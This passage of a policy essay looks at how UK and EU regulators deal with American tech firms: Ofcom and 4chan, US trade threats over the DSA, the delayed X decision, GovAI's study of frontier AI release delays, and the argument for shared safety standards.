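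*Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, by 4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), treats the case as over. It quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the fines. Byrne is probably right about the fines, but Ofcom can still ask a UK court to have 4chan blocked, and Byrne says his client would accept that.

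Byrne also writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If so, open defiance is rare, though some of the others may have ignored Ofcom or left the UK. The largest companies have challenged Ofcom in British courts instead. Meta, TikTok and X contested its data requests and lost, The Straits Times reported. In a separate UK case, Meta is challenging how Ofcom calculates fines. It argues that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose penalties of "unprecedented" size, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. These companies have UK customers and assets to lose, so they have good reason to contest the rules rather than ignore them.

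Congress could make it easier for Americans to sue Ofcom. According to Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act would each remove foreign regulators' immunity when Americans sue them over censorship. Both bills were before Congress in October 2026. If either passes, a case like 4chan's could go ahead.

### Services that block UK users

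Other services have avoided the dispute by leaving the UK market. Tsai quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that four of the sites with unpaid fines have blocked UK users and three are still running unchanged. The image-hosting site Imgur also blocked UK users in autumn 2025, but its owner was facing a data protection investigation over children's information at the time, so the OSA was at most part of the reason.

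When a pornography site blocks UK users, Ofcom has partly succeeded. British children can no longer open the site without a VPN, although British adults also lose access to lawful material. Withdrawing a frontier AI model from the UK would be a much worse outcome, because British users would lose its benefits while people elsewhere could still use it to attack British computers.

### The US government's objections

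The US government's complaints are mostly about the EU. Within two weeks of the Commission's fine on X in December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against European companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the Trade Representative said US law allowed fees or restrictions on foreign services, and named firms that had enjoyed free access to the American market, including the French AI developer Mistral. Bloomberg Government's *US Trade Wars Look Set to Ensnare Services Economy* (2025) adds that the threat extended to other countries with an "EU-style strategy". A British government planning a frontier AI law would have to take that threat seriously.

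On 23 December the State Department said it would deny visas to five Europeans, DW reported. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA, and four people from organisations that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of the four, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives permanently in the United States. He sued and won an order temporarily barring the administration from arresting or detaining him, according to Miller Mayer's *European Leaders Denounce U.S. Travel Sanctions Attributed to ‘Censorship’*.

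A separate lawsuit by a coalition of technology researchers challenges a wider visa policy aimed at people who work on content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation. A federal judge suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 while the case continues (EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*). A regulator that depends on outside researchers for evidence, as the Commission partly does, should worry about the policy, because a researcher in the US on a visa might decide that studying a platform for the EU is not worth the risk.

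The trade dispute grew in July 2026:

- On 21 July, Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act.
- Two days later the US Trade Representative said that a fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act created uncertainty for the EU–US trade deal (Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026)).
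- On 24 July President Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices over the fines on American technology companies and accused the EU of "robbing" them, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*.

That investigation does not appear to have produced a result by early December. USTR (2026) published findings on 14 economies under the same trade law in November, but they concern excess manufacturing capacity. The US government has also said it will join X's court challenge to the €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

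The DSA's record does not fit the complaint that it singles out American companies. Peers notes that nearly half of the companies in the top tier are not American. The Chinese marketplaces Temu and AliExpress received €750 million (86%) of the €870 million in the first three fines. But the American complaint also covers competition law and digital taxes, under which US companies have much more at stake. An AI safety rule could become part of the same complaint even if American developers had no particular objection to it.

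### Did political pressure affect DSA decisions?

On 17 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had stalled its case against X during trade talks with the United States. The article, also published in The Irish Times as *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (2025), said the Commission would miss its target of finishing before the summer recess. The Star's *EU stalls probe into Musk's X amid US trade talks, FT reports* (2025) adds that the sources were three officials and that a decision was likely once the talks became clearer. A Commission spokesperson replied that the case was continuing and that enforcement was independent of the talks.

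The documented facts are that officials described a delay and linked it to trade, the Commission denied the link, and the decision came in December. The claim that the Commission would have decided earlier without American pressure is an inference. Newman (2025) disputes it in *EU’s X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics*, although he also found that the Commission had become sensitive about how it talked about enforcement.

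The timing of the cases is only weak evidence that politics slowed the decision against X. The Commission took almost 17 months to get from preliminary findings to a decision in that case, compared with about 13 for AliExpress and 10 for Temu. But the first decision under a new law would also be expected to take longer, and the AliExpress case took longer from start to finish. The decision on X came more than four months after the EU and the United States announced their trade deal in late July 2025, so the trade talks alone cannot explain the whole delay.

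Critics have a somewhat better case that the Commission became timid. Alaphilippe (2026) argues in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that it was afraid to present its first fine as a victory. Critics could also point out that it accepted X's action plan after the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, and that it imposed no interim measures over Grok. Each of these may have a legal or practical explanation, and no public document shows that trade was the reason. The Commission has also continued to act against American companies. It designated ChatGPT five weeks after Trump announced his investigation and issued new preliminary findings against Meta in December 2026.

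The Commission could reduce the suspicion by publishing a target date for each stage of a case and explaining any delay. This would make political delays harder to hide and ordinary ones easier to defend. It matters more for the AI Office, because the Commission both negotiates trade for the EU and enforces the AI Act, and a few American companies make most of the models the Act covers.

### What the study of delayed AI releases found

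The main fear about frontier AI rules is that developers will keep their best models out of countries that regulate them. One well-known delay involved OpenAI's video generator Sora, which launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and UK in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how common this is. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The figures of 11% for the EU and 7% for the UK come from this comparison.

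Those percentages come to about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases probably counts a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases (82%) to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or unsupported languages. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data.

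GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delays, and Figueiredo (2026) reports the same conclusion in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But this does not rule out that the Act can cause delays, because its rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The study also cannot show what would have happened without regulation. Public sources may repeat a company's explanation, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame the existing ones. The UK and EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If so, uncertainty about data protection caused most of the four-point gap, which would make the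 gap a poor guide to the effects of safety testing.

Simple percentages also give minor and major releases equal weight. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on an index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but software developers in Europe could use the model from the first day.

Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 there were none for publicly released models. The study's evidence of delays is therefore mostly from earlier years, though Smith cites it to argue that regulation "is already delaying" British access. GovAI also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. It suggests that American national security policy, which would still affect Britain if it repealed all its AI rules, may now be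 the greater barrier to access.

### Who needs whom?

Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models because it has no developer of its own that makes general-purpose models at the frontier. In October 2026 researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. A country that lost access to such tools would be slower to repair its software. Developers know this, and may doubt that ministers would ever carry out a threat to remove their models. The business secretary rejected mandatory testing on the grounds that Britain might lose access if it acted alone, which suggests that such doubts would be justified.

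The threat is even weaker against a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights and earns nothing in Europe, because it would have little to lose there.

On the other hand, developers that charge for their models want European customers, who already use ChatGPT in very large numbers. Most leading American developers signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, although Meta refused. Leaving Europe would not free them from regulation either, because California's law, which has similar duties, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that the United States is arriving at similar protections through its courts and states (Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). She has an obvious interest in making this argument, but California's law supports it.

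The dependence argument seems strongest against a ban and weakest against modest duties. A developer is unlikely to leave the EU market to avoid writing a report it already writes for California, but it might well leave a smaller market to avoid an unusual and expensive test.

### Shared standards or separate rules

Suppose that complying with each separate set of national rules costs a developer €100 million a year. Before that cost, the developer makes a yearly profit of €800 million in the EU, €150 million in the UK and €60 million in a smaller country. It would comply in the EU and the UK but leave the smaller country. If the smaller country accepted the developer's EU safety report and required only €5 million of extra work, the developer would stay. Shared standards therefore help small markets most, but they would also let the UK require more without driving the developer out.

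Shared rules would also make retaliation harder. The United States can threaten a country that writes its own rules, but it would be awkward to punish a country for requiring the same incident report that California does.

Governments are unlikely to agree on everything. Existing laws already differ on basic points such as the compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, and that international meetings have moved away from safety towards investment and adoption. A standard that needs every government's consent could end up very weak, and any mistake in it would be repeated everywhere.

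Platform regulators have managed without common standards, despite some drawbacks. Britain and the EU take different positions on face estimation, which is inconvenient for pornography sites, but the two systems can coexist because each protects its own children. Governments have a stronger reason to cooperate on frontier AI, since a failure in one country can harm people everywhere and there are too few expert evaluators for every regulator to repeat every test.

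A sensible compromise would be for regulators to share evidence but still decide nationally what level of risk to accept. They could agree on the form of a safety report, a minimum set of tests and the deadlines for reporting an incident, and accept one another's results unless they had a specific reason for doubt. Each would keep its power to act in an emergency. The UK could start without a treaty by accepting reports written under the EU's Code, then ask for more only where those reports leave out a risk that matters to Britain.
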